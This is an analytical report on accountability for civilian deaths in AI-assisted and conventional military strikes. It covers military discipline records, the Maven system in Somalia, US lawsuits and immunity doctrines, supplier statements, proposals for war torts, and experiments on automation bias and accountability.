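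Israel acted much faster after its drones attacked a convoy of World Central Kitchen, an aid charity, on April 1, 2024. The army said that a drone operator had mistaken a bag for a gun, and that the camera could not pick out the charity's logos on the car roofs in the dark. The charity had agreed its route with the army, but the details had not reached the people directing the drone. Within four days the army had dismissed a reserve colonel and a major, and reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and the southern region. It said the attack had seriously violated its procedures.

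In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. People watching drone video had followed the aid worker's car for about eight hours and become convinced that it carried a bomb. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Yet he called the strike an "honest mistake" that violated no law, and in December the defence secretary approved recommendations that included no punishment.

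The Kunduz case is harder to classify. An American gunship was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. After the gunship moved to avoid a possible missile, its targeting computer pointed to an empty field, so the crew searched nearby and chose a building that roughly matched the description. It was a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. When the gunship returned to its original position, the computer pointed to the right building, but the crew stayed with the one they had chosen. They also sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match in time.

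Investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. US Central Command said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It announced administrative measures against 16 people, including reprimands, counselling and one removal from command. Negligent homicide does not require proof of intent, so US commanders could still have considered that charge.

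Breaking an order makes punishment more likely but does not guarantee it. The Patriot crews who violated launch procedures in 2003 apparently went unpunished. One good reason for the link is that a recording can prove a controller said "hold fire", while it is much harder to prove that someone looked at a picture too briefly. If the rules for a decision-support system let an approver accept its label without further checks, an approver who does so may not have broken any order.

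Maven's part in the Barisha attack became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most surveillance was on the compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and cost a third, Barakat, an arm. Barakat later said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

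The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Without those results, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the commander knew that the detection came from software, or whether anyone tried to establish who was in the vehicle. Maven may have correctly detected a vehicle, but deciding that its passengers were enemies was a separate step, and an accurate detection does not excuse an error in that decision.

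### Counting the files

Azmat Khan and colleagues at The New York Times obtained 1,311 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. They reported in December 2021 that none included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

The absence of any finding of serious carelessness across so many assessments does not prove that nobody was punished. The main purpose of these assessments is to decide whether a report of civilian casualties is credible, and any discipline might appear in a separate file that the Pentagon would keep private. But a finding of serious carelessness should normally have led to a referral, and the complete absence of such findings is hard to explain by separate record-keeping alone.

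Investigators often had little evidence. *In Search of Answers* (2020), by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, examined 228 American investigations of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria and found that only 16 per cent included a visit to the site. Some sites were too dangerous to reach, but a reviewer who sees only the attacker's video is likely to repeat the attacker's mistake.

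American courts-martial do convict people for violence in war when the evidence of a crime is stronger. In 2024 the podcast *In the Dark* and The New Yorker published a database of possible American war crimes since 2001. In 151 cases, involving 572 suspects, military investigators had found grounds to believe that someone had committed a crime or used unjustified force. Courts convicted 130 of the suspects, about 23 per cent. Many of these cases involved deliberate killing or abuse by troops on the ground, so the figure can't be used to estimate the conviction rate for mistaken airstrikes.

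Reviews of Israeli investigations also find few sanctions. The Israeli human rights group Yesh Din counted 1,260 complaints about harm by soldiers to Palestinians between 2017 and 2021, which led to 11 indictments, or fewer than one in 100. Most of the complaints concerned matters such as shootings, violence and property damage that were unrelated to target lists.

Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, examined 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 that Israel's military had said it was investigating or would investigate. Seven ended with no finding of fault, and 39 were still open or had no reported result. In the other six, including the World Central Kitchen attack, the military acknowledged some error or misconduct. One case led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees.

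The group used English-language news reports, so it could have missed outcomes that only the Hebrew press covered. Open cases may still end in prosecution. The count is better evidence of delay than of impunity, although the two become harder to tell apart as years pass and witnesses forget.

These collections can show how rarely armed forces punish people for civilian harm. None of them records whether software proposed the target, so they can't show whether using software makes punishment more or less likely.

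### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

The closest attempt to measure AI's effect on civilian harm came in November 2026, when Airwars and The Intercept compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there. The study examined deaths, not discipline. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), takes the date of Maven's arrival, December 2017, from Manson's book. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so Shabibi could only compare all reported strikes in the two years on either side of that date.

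Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the study and gives its main figures. The death figures use Airwars's lowest documented count.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to the United States | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

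Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be a coincidence. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the true risk had not changed and each strike were independent, a difference at least that large would appear roughly one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is much too big to be a coincidence, but it has several possible causes.

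In 2017, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia by designating part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. The military also relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

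Maven could still have contributed, because its purpose was to find more targets and process them faster. Its earliest models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, according to Manson. They may have done better in Somalia, since developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Palantir said Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi fairly concluded that there was no evidence Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, but the figures do not show that it increased harm either.

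A comparison with Yemen might help, because the administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of that country in the same year. If deaths per strike rose as much there without Maven, the rules would be the more likely cause. Researchers would first need to know where the Pentagon used Maven, and ideally which strikes it assisted.

The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that a broad count can attribute another country's strike to the United States. Airwars' totals have also changed. In February 2020, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported Airwars' estimate of 71 to 139 civilians killed since 2007. The two periods in the new study cover only four of those years but add up to at least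 104 deaths. Airwars must have found more deaths or changed what it includes, and either change could affect the two periods differently.

### What a low rate of punishment can mean

US Africa Command's official count of civilian deaths stood at two in February 2020, almost certainly a woman and her young daughter killed by a drone strike in April 2018. The Pentagon's investigation of the strike, published by The Intercept (2023), acknowledged both deaths but found that the people responsible had followed standard procedures and the rules of engagement. The strike took place four months after Maven reached Somalia, though no public evidence connects it to Maven.

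One possible explanation is that everyone behaved properly, since a force can check a target carefully and still be wrong. If this were the usual explanation, good investigations should regularly describe what the approver checked and why the check missed the civilians.

Some investigations are too weak to support any conclusion. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) examined an Army inquiry that had cleared the officers involved in a friendly-fire incident during the 1991 Gulf War, in which American troops killed one soldier and wounded another. GAO found that investigators had never tried to resolve contradictory claims about whether there had been warning shots and return fire. Without resolving them, the Army could hardly know whether the officers had acted reasonably.

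The military can also reverse its findings on whether an attack harmed civilians. Airwars reports that officials twice dismissed claims about an attack on March 18, 2019, at Baghuz in Syria, and reopened the case only after widespread press attention. The United States had admitted fewer than 30 civilian deaths in that part of the campaign, while Airwars put the minimum at 695. A later review confirmed civilian deaths at Baghuz but found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

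Baghuz also supports a third explanation, that the standard excuses honest error. Better evidence changed the official account of who had died but did not lead to a punishment. The Kabul case is similar. Investigators had good video and senior officers admitted the mistake, but the military still found nothing to punish. Such a standard can be fair to people making hard decisions. But when investigators ask only whether the approver sincerely believed the target was hostile, the test they apply is closer to the one for a war crime than the one for negligence.

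Nobody can calculate how much each explanation contributes, because every count starts with incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Suppose that 1,000 strikes harm civilians. The military accepts reports of 100 of them as credible, fully investigates 20 and punishes someone in five of those cases. Punishment then follows 0.5 per cent of harmful strikes, 5 per cent of accepted reports and 25 per cent of full investigations. All three figures are correct, so a government and its critics can each cite the one they prefer.

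Discipline rates depend on which cases are counted. After the Black Hawk shootdown, a famous disaster that killed Americans and their allies, ten of the 14 officers under investigation received at least a disciplinary letter. The New York Times found no discipline in 1,311 files, but those include many reports that officials rejected early on. Commanders can also keep punishments private, as the Navy did after the Gettysburg incident, so the published rate is too low.

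The official record may grow or shrink for political reasons. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, August 2026) described a report to Congress in which the Pentagon acknowledged those deaths in Yemen. Africa Command, by contrast, had announced 106 airstrikes in Somalia by December 3, 2026, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026), but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

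## Lawsuits against governments and the makers of the systems

Bereaved families can sue without waiting for a prosecutor or a general to act. They usually have to show only that carelessness probably caused the deaths, and a civil court can order the other side to hand over its records. But in the United States, families whose relatives died in a mistaken American attack almost never get a trial. Several rules block their cases before a judge looks at the evidence, and relatives of the people on Iran Air Flight 655 tested most of those rules in a single case.

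### Suing the United States

Sovereign immunity means nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many careless acts by federal employees. A 1988 amendment makes the government the defendant in place of any employee who was doing official work, so the fish packers' families could not sue the commander who approved the strike on the shed.

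The Act withholds consent for several kinds of claim, including any that arises in a foreign country. The Supreme Court ruled in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this exclusion covers every injury suffered abroad, even if American officials planned the action at home. A claim over Minab would probably fail on that ground alone, even though Central Command, whose officers worked out the coordinates, is based in Florida. Another exclusion protects policy choices, such as how many analysts to employ or how many false labels to tolerate in software. The Act also bars claims over the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war".

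*Feres v. United States* (1950), which arose from a soldier's death in a barracks fire, further limits lawsuits by relatives of service members. The Supreme Court held that the government is not liable under the Act for injuries that arise from military service, partly because the military already pays benefits to the injured and bereaved. The rule would prevent the family of Nathan White, the pilot killed by a Patriot battery in 2003, from suing the Army, however badly its soldiers handled the launch. Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly asked the Court to reconsider *Feres*. Congress has made only a narrow exception, which since 2019 has let service members claim for malpractice in military hospitals. The Pentagon decides those claims itself.

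Judges may also refuse to hear a case because the Constitution leaves the decision to the president or Congress, which lawyers call a political question. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa factory in Sudan, which President Clinton linked to chemical weapons. Its owners, who said it made only medicine, sued. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their case in 2010, reasoning that judges have no standards for deciding whether a president chose the right target. In 2017 the court relied on that ruling to dismiss a suit by relatives of two men whom an American drone had killed in Yemen. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote separately that congressional oversight of such strikes "is a joke", though she agreed that precedent required the dismissal.

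### The case over Flight 655

Some of the passengers' relatives sued the United States and several companies that had helped build Aegis. They accused the crew of negligence and the companies of defective design. A trial court dismissed the case, and the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The appeals judges did not think the case raised a political question. They reasoned that courts had examined military decisions before and that the relatives wanted only money, which judges know how to award. An order on how the armed forces should operate would have been much harder to justify.

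The relatives lost because of the exclusion for combat in a "time of war". Congress had never declared war on Iran, but the judges held that a time of war exists whenever the executive deliberately sends American forces into an organised series of hostile encounters, on a significant scale, with another country's forces. The clashes in the Gulf met that test, and the 2026 campaign against Iran plainly would too.

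The judges gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted this exclusion. The threat of liability makes people more careful, and Congress did not want sailors in combat to hesitate when they needed to be bold. War also injures so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only those whom American negligence had harmed. Finally, few Americans would want to punish service members for harming foreigners while defending their own lives.

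The court wrote that the exclusion applies "whether those selecting the target act wisely or foolishly", and it would have applied even if the crew had known the aircraft was an airliner. Under this reasoning, an officer gains no legal advantage by checking the altitude before firing.

The point about boldness is much weaker for a strike planned over weeks than for one a captain must decide on in minutes, but the court's test treats both the same. The argument against compensating only a few victims also looks weaker because the US government later chose to pay the families of the Iranians on Flight 655.

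The claim against the companies also failed. The judges reasoned that because the Navy owed the passengers no duty of care in combat, making its suppliers pay would impose that duty indirectly. The court therefore never considered whether the altitude display was badly designed, a question the Navy's own inquiry had also barely addressed.

### When the military approved the design

Suppliers have another defence, which also works in peacetime. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed off Virginia. His father argued that he could not escape because the emergency hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded $725,000 against the manufacturer. The Supreme Court heard the case as *Boyle v. United Technologies*. On June 27, 1988, six days before the Vincennes fired, it ruled by five votes to four that such claims fail if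 three conditions are met:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority thought that weighing safety against military performance was the government's job, and that suppliers would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. They required a warning because a supplier might otherwise gain by keeping quiet. The rule gives a company good reason to report known faults but does little to make it look for more.

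It is unclear how the defence applies to machine learning. An official can approve an engineer's drawing of a hatch, but nobody at the Pentagon specifies how a classifier should tell fish crates from torpedo containers. The contract might require only that it label 85 per cent of test pictures correctly. The supplier would argue that this is a precise specification and that the software met it. The families would reply that officials had approved a score without knowing what features of a picture the model relied on. Their argument seems stronger if the Pentagon bought a ready-made commercial model, because the supplier then made nearly all the design choices. But *Koohi* could still defeat the claim if the military used the model in combat.

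Similar suits by military families have failed. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993), relatives of six US marines killed by an American missile in the Gulf War said the missile was defective. A federal judge dismissed the case, partly because a court could not investigate the missile without also investigating how the military had used it. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), a family blamed the makers of the defensive weapons on USS Stark, a frigate that Iraqi missiles hit in 1987. The courts dismissed that case because the evidence about how the weapons worked was a state secret. The government could also argue that logs from the Maven Smart System are state secrets.

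### What the Abu Ghraib cases changed

Some contractors have lost such lawsuits. Iraqis who had been held at Abu Ghraib, where American guards and interrogators abused detainees in 2003 and 2004, sued the companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the appeals court in Washington took an approach close to *Koohi* and protected contractors who work as part of combat operations under military command. But in *Al Shimari v. CACI*, the appeals court in Virginia ruled in 2016 that the political-question doctrine does not protect unlawful conduct, even if the military controlled the contractor. In November 2024, 16 years after that suit began, a jury awarded three former detainees $42 million against CACI, and the company appealed.

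Despite its size, the verdict is of limited use to victims of a wrong target, because torture is unlawful whoever orders it, whereas a company whose software mislabels a school has usually been careless at worst. Families might do better if they could show that a supplier had broken the military's instructions. That was the issue in *Hencely v. Fluor*, which the Supreme Court heard in November 2025. A soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at Bagram air base in Afghanistan said that Fluor had broken its Army contract by failing to supervise the bomber, who worked for one of its subcontractors. A software company that skipped a required test, or replaced a model without telling the Pentagon, might face a similar claim.

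### The settlement of 1996

In May 1989, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. It relied mainly on civil aviation treaties, which allow one member to bring a dispute with another before the court. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, but the two governments settled in February 1996, before the judges had ruled on that or on the attack.

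The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It paid another $70 million to settle unrelated banking claims, so the total of $131.8 million in some accounts overstates what the families received. The US government expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability, and called the compensation *ex gratia*, meaning it did not consider itself obliged to pay.

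Families waited nearly eight years for this, and they depended on Iran having a treaty it could invoke. Iran would find it harder to invoke one today, because the aviation treaties do not cover an attack on a school, and in 2018 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the 1955 Treaty of Amity, which Iran had used in other cases at the court.

When the US military pays families after a mistaken strike, it usually pays far less. The Foreign Claims Act, which covers damage abroad such as traffic accidents, excludes harm from combat, but commanders can offer condolence payments. After American aircrew destroyed the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military paid about $6,000 for each person killed, one-fiftieth of the sum for a wage earner on Flight 655. A 2019 law let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on such payments worldwide. If it had spent a year's allowance on the 157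 Minab victims whom Airwars has identified, their families would have received about $19,000 per death.

Condolence payments require no proof of fault, so the military can make them quickly and without having to find out who failed to check the target.

### Lawsuits over Minab and the Iran war

Some of the current lawsuits concern the Minab strike, while others challenge President Trump's legal authority to wage the war. Most information about the Minab suits comes from Iranian officials, so it is one party's account of its own case. Their statements appear in Iranian state media, such as Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries* (2026) and Al-Alam's *محكمة طهران العليا تبدأ جلسات محاكمة المتورطين بمجزرة مدرسة ميناب* (2026), and are repeated by other outlets, including in Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab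 School Strike* (2026) and Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states* (2026). The main constitutional suit is better documented because Al Jazeera obtained the complaint and described it in a report that appears in the Dominican Republic Post's *Iranian-American group sues Trump over war* (2026).

| Court | Who is suing | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts in the United States and four European countries | Iran's government | The Minab strike | Some suits filed, others awaiting registration, according to Sputnik |
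| A court in Tehran | Families of the Minab dead | The Minab strike | Hearings began on November 24, according to Al-Alam |
| Iran-US Claims Tribunal, The Hague | Iran's government | The June 2025 war; a second complaint will cover the 2026 war | First complaint received, second nearly ready, according to Israel National News |
| Federal court in Washington | National Iranian American Council, against President Trump | War without approval from Congress | Filed on September 24, according to the Dominican Republic Post |

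The first row is the least certain. Majid Ansari, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs, said that Iran had sent evidence to courts in all five countries, but he is not reported to have named a court, defendant or legal ground. Press TV's headline says the lawsuits have been filed, but Sputnik, citing Press TV, says that some are still being registered. Ansari also said that Iran was considering going to the International Criminal Court.

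European judges would probably have to dismiss a suit against the United States itself. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Second World War massacres sue Germany in Italian courts. Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid this immunity by suing the European state that helped. Relatives of the men killed by the drone in Yemen tried this in Germany, because the American base at Ramstein relays signals to drones. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025, though it accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad.

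Families can testify at hearings in Tehran, as in Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026), which describes the first hearing over Minab. Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026) quotes Hassan Abdolianpour, a judiciary official, as saying that Iran has already enforced some of these judgments. According to Israel National News, he also said Iran had seized American assets and ships. But Iran can normally seize only property within its reach, which makes awards hard to collect. American courts have for decades awarded damages against Iran under an exception to immunity for states that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism, so each country now has large judgments that the other refuses to pay.

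The tribunal in The Hague avoids the problem of immunity because Iran and the United States created it themselves, in the 1981 agreements that ended the Tehran hostage crisis. Iran would most likely base its claim on the American promise in those agreements not to intervene in its internal affairs. If it did, the judges would examine the decision to attack Iran and might say very little about who checked the school.

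The National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group, asks the court in Washington to halt the military action and declare the war unconstitutional. It says in its complaint that air strikes killed or injured relatives of some plaintiffs. On December 4, Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court* (2026) described a case brought by NIAC and eight bereaved Iranians. This may be an expanded version of the September suit or a new one.

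Victims who sue for money face the exclusion for combat, while those who ask a judge to stop the war seek the kind of order that the *Koohi* judges thought courts were least able to give. Courts have dismissed earlier war-powers suits, often because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they could not show the right kind of personal injury. NIAC's bereaved plaintiffs may find it easier to show standing. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, argues that courts should step in because otherwise there are "realistically no checks" on a president who wages war alone, as Common Dreams reported earlier in the year.

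Congress has since acted, which helps NIAC. The group's president, Jamal Abdi, told Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Iranian American Organization Sues Trump to Demand End to War on Iran*, that Congress has formally declared that the war must end. But the measure, H.Con.Res.86, is a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president for signature, and a 1983 Supreme Court ruling makes it doubtful that such a resolution can bind him. Demand Progress, an American campaign group, has urged Congress to go to court to enforce it and to support any suit by service members' families. Representative John Larson announced in July that he would sue as well, according to his office's *‘We Must Cut Off Funding’* (2026).

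Even a complete victory for NIAC would not establish that anyone was careless at Minab. It would probably not make damages available either, because under *Koohi* a "time of war" depends on a deliberate decision by the executive and does not require approval from Congress.

### What the suppliers say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. He said any use in the Minab strike would not have crossed the company's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) accused him of shifting blame to the military and an unnamed person.

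Amodei's answer is consistent with Anthropic's policy, which forbids fully autonomous weapons but allows the military to use Claude for targeting if a person makes the decision. His answer does not settle whether Anthropic shares responsibility. If Claude wrongly described the building as active and an officer believed it, both the description and the officer's approval would be causes of the deaths. Anthropic also cannot correct errors that the Pentagon does not report to it, and Amodei's uncertainty suggests that the company may know little about how the military used Claude.

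OpenAI takes a similar position. When it agreed to supply the Pentagon in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, named human responsibility for the use of force as one of its main principles. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) reported in November that the company was making civilian protection part of its message to Washington. This seems to raise the question of what Palantir owes when that protection fails. Palantir has long presented its software as support for human decisions, which leaves responsibility for the final choice with its customers.

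### How juries divide the blame for car crashes

American courts do not treat a human decision as a complete defence when a car's driver-assistance system contributes to a death. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee admitted he had not been watching the road.

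In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely to blame. The plaintiffs said that the name Autopilot encouraged too much trust, and that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for. Their expert recovered crash data from the car after Tesla had said it could not find the data.

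The maker is not always held responsible. In California in 2023, a jury cleared Tesla over a crash that killed the driver, Micah Lee. In another California case, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people. The driver received probation for manslaughter, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

A jury might give a military supplier a smaller share of the fault than Tesla, because Tesla sells to the public and writes its own advertisements, while the Pentagon has engineers who test what it buys and officers who train the users. Dividing the fault this way would still suit the strike on the shed well. Suppose a jury valued the families' losses at $40 million and put 50 per cent of the fault on the commander, 30 per cent on the agency that kept the database and 20 per cent on the developer. If each paid only its own share, the developer would owe $8 million. Under current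 American law, immunity would prevent the families from recovering the government's $32 million, the reasoning in *Koohi* would probably prevent them from recovering the rest, and no jury would examine how the developer had trained the model.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholar who compared Minab with earlier American mistakes in Afghanistan, has proposed a way around these barriers. *War Torts* (2022) argues that states should pay for the harm they cause to civilians in war, whether or not the attack was lawful. Crootof had developed the idea for autonomous weapons in a 2016 article. Some domestic law already works this way. A company that uses explosives to clear rock must usually pay for a neighbour's broken windows, however careful it was, and may also face prosecution if it committed a crime.

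The main advantage for the fish packers' families is that they would have to prove only that the attack killed their relatives and that those relatives were civilians, not what the commander believed or why the software produced the wrong label. The attacking state could then decide whether better software, newer pictures or more analysts would be the cheapest way to reduce its payments.

Critics can object that this puts a price on killing civilians, and that a rich state might treat the payments as a fee. That worry has some basis. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed in Iran between February 28 and April 7, 2026. At the average paid for the Iranians on Flight 655, about $249,000, compensating their families would cost roughly $590 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the $87.6 billion in extra funding that, according to Demand Progress,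 Trump has requested, and it would still be less than 2 per cent if the payments were doubled to allow for inflation. The money would matter a great deal to the families but might hardly affect how the Pentagon chooses targets. Still, the usual payment for a civilian death is now a few thousand dollars or nothing, so the objection is a better argument for larger payments than for none.

A more difficult objection is that if whoever carries out an attack always pays, a defender can increase what the other side owes by placing soldiers among civilians. A country resisting an invasion would also owe money for harm it caused while lawfully defending itself. Lawmakers could reduce a payment when the other side had deliberately endangered its own people, but then someone would have to decide who was at fault, bringing back the delays the scheme is meant to avoid. Strict liability also does not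 identify which officer or company made the mistake, and a state could pay promptly to end an investigation.

States would also have to agree to such a treaty, and those that carry out the most air strikes have the least reason to, so it seems a long way off. Congress could adopt part of the idea without a treaty by setting a fixed payment for each civilian American forces kill and requiring the Pentagon to publish, with each payment, what its staff checked before the attack.

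## Experiments on blame and on checking the machine

Disciplinary files and court judgments record what happened to people after a mistaken attack, but they can't show whether the officer who approved it would have checked the target folder more carefully if they had expected to answer for the result. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested the effect of accountability by giving volunteers an imperfect automated assistant and telling some of them that they would have to account for their work. Other researchers have asked members of the public whom they blame for accidents described to them.

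### A flight simulator with an unreliable assistant

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and were told to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were.

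The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no alert, and a student who missed the event made an error of omission. On the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who followed it made an error of commission.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of six with no alert | 2.4 | 0.2 |
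| Wrong instructions obeyed, out of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid followed almost two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though on average they thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong. They still did better overall because the aid helped so much with ordinary events. A commander who saw only the overall score would reasonably keep using the aid.

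Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used the same kind of task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. They again used students, and told most of them that they would have to justify one of four things afterwards: their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they kept the marker on the target. The rest did not have to justify anything.

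Students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Being held accountable for speed or for the joystick task did not have this effect. The researchers attributed errors of omission to lapses in attention. They thought errors of commission came partly from not looking at the other instruments and partly from a belief that the aid's judgement was better.

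An officer can therefore be held strictly accountable and still have no reason to check the machine. If a headquarters records how many targets each approver clears in a shift, its approvers are in much the same position as the students who were held accountable for speed.

### Professionals, crews and combat tasks

Airline pilots responded differently. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they flew and used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students.

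The second finding is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The first may be more useful to armed forces. A pilot already risks a career and many lives on every flight, so having to explain a simulator session to a psychologist probably adds little pressure. An officer who approves attacks is more like the pilot than like the student, so another memo reminding officers that they are accountable might have as little effect.

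In another experiment in Skitka's report, students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs were just as likely to miss events and obey wrong instructions. This is discouraging for any headquarters that relies on several people reviewing the same folder, although real reviewers often have different expertise and the students did not. Training that explained automation bias made students less likely to obey wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events.

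*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test closer to air defence. Fifty-two students had to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. Each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students.

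More recent research on AI advice has rarely varied accountability directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks that resembled their real work. Five of the nine used people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them to judge questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

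Those online participants may have had little incentive to check, but the experts also knew more, so the comparison cannot separate motivation from skill. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, may help by varying whether people who forecast product demand are accountable for an AI tool's errors, but it runs until December 2027 and has no results yet.

### Answering for the method or the result

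Armed forces can hold the person who approved a decision accountable for its outcome or for how they made it. Many psychologists have preferred judging how the decision was made, because they found that people who must answer for results tend to become anxious, think less carefully and stick with failing plans.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this over ten months with 1,850 volunteer forecasters. The volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test or Russia's annexation of more Ukrainian territory. The researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy only, on method only, or on both with equal weight. They assessed method using other forecasters' ratings of each volunteer's written reasoning and measures of effort, such as how often the volunteer opened news stories.

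The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and measured their error on a scale where zero is perfect. Forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy had the lowest error, 0.28, compared with 0.30 under the mixed rule and 0.33 for those held accountable for their method. On questions with two possible answers, a forecaster would score roughly 0.28 by always giving the right answer a 63 per cent chance, and 0.33 by giving it 59 per cent. The gap grew over the ten months. But forecasters held accountable for their method wrote explanations that helped other forecasters more.

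A further group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41. The researchers acknowledge that this group is not properly comparable, because they recruited it separately and gave it no training or feedback. They also misdescribe earlier work, citing an experiment by Skitka's team as evidence that accountability for outcomes made pilots better at improvising. That experiment used students and compared people with an automated aid to people without one.

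The forecasters learned how their predictions had turned out about three times a month, which gave them a chance to improve, but the commander who approved the strike on the fishing shed might never learn what was inside. Armed forces often find out about a wrong target only if journalists or relatives report it, so they can hold approvers to account for outcomes in only a small, unrepresentative share of cases. However, they can review how any decision was made, for instance by reading a random sample of folders each week and asking the approvers to explain their decisions.

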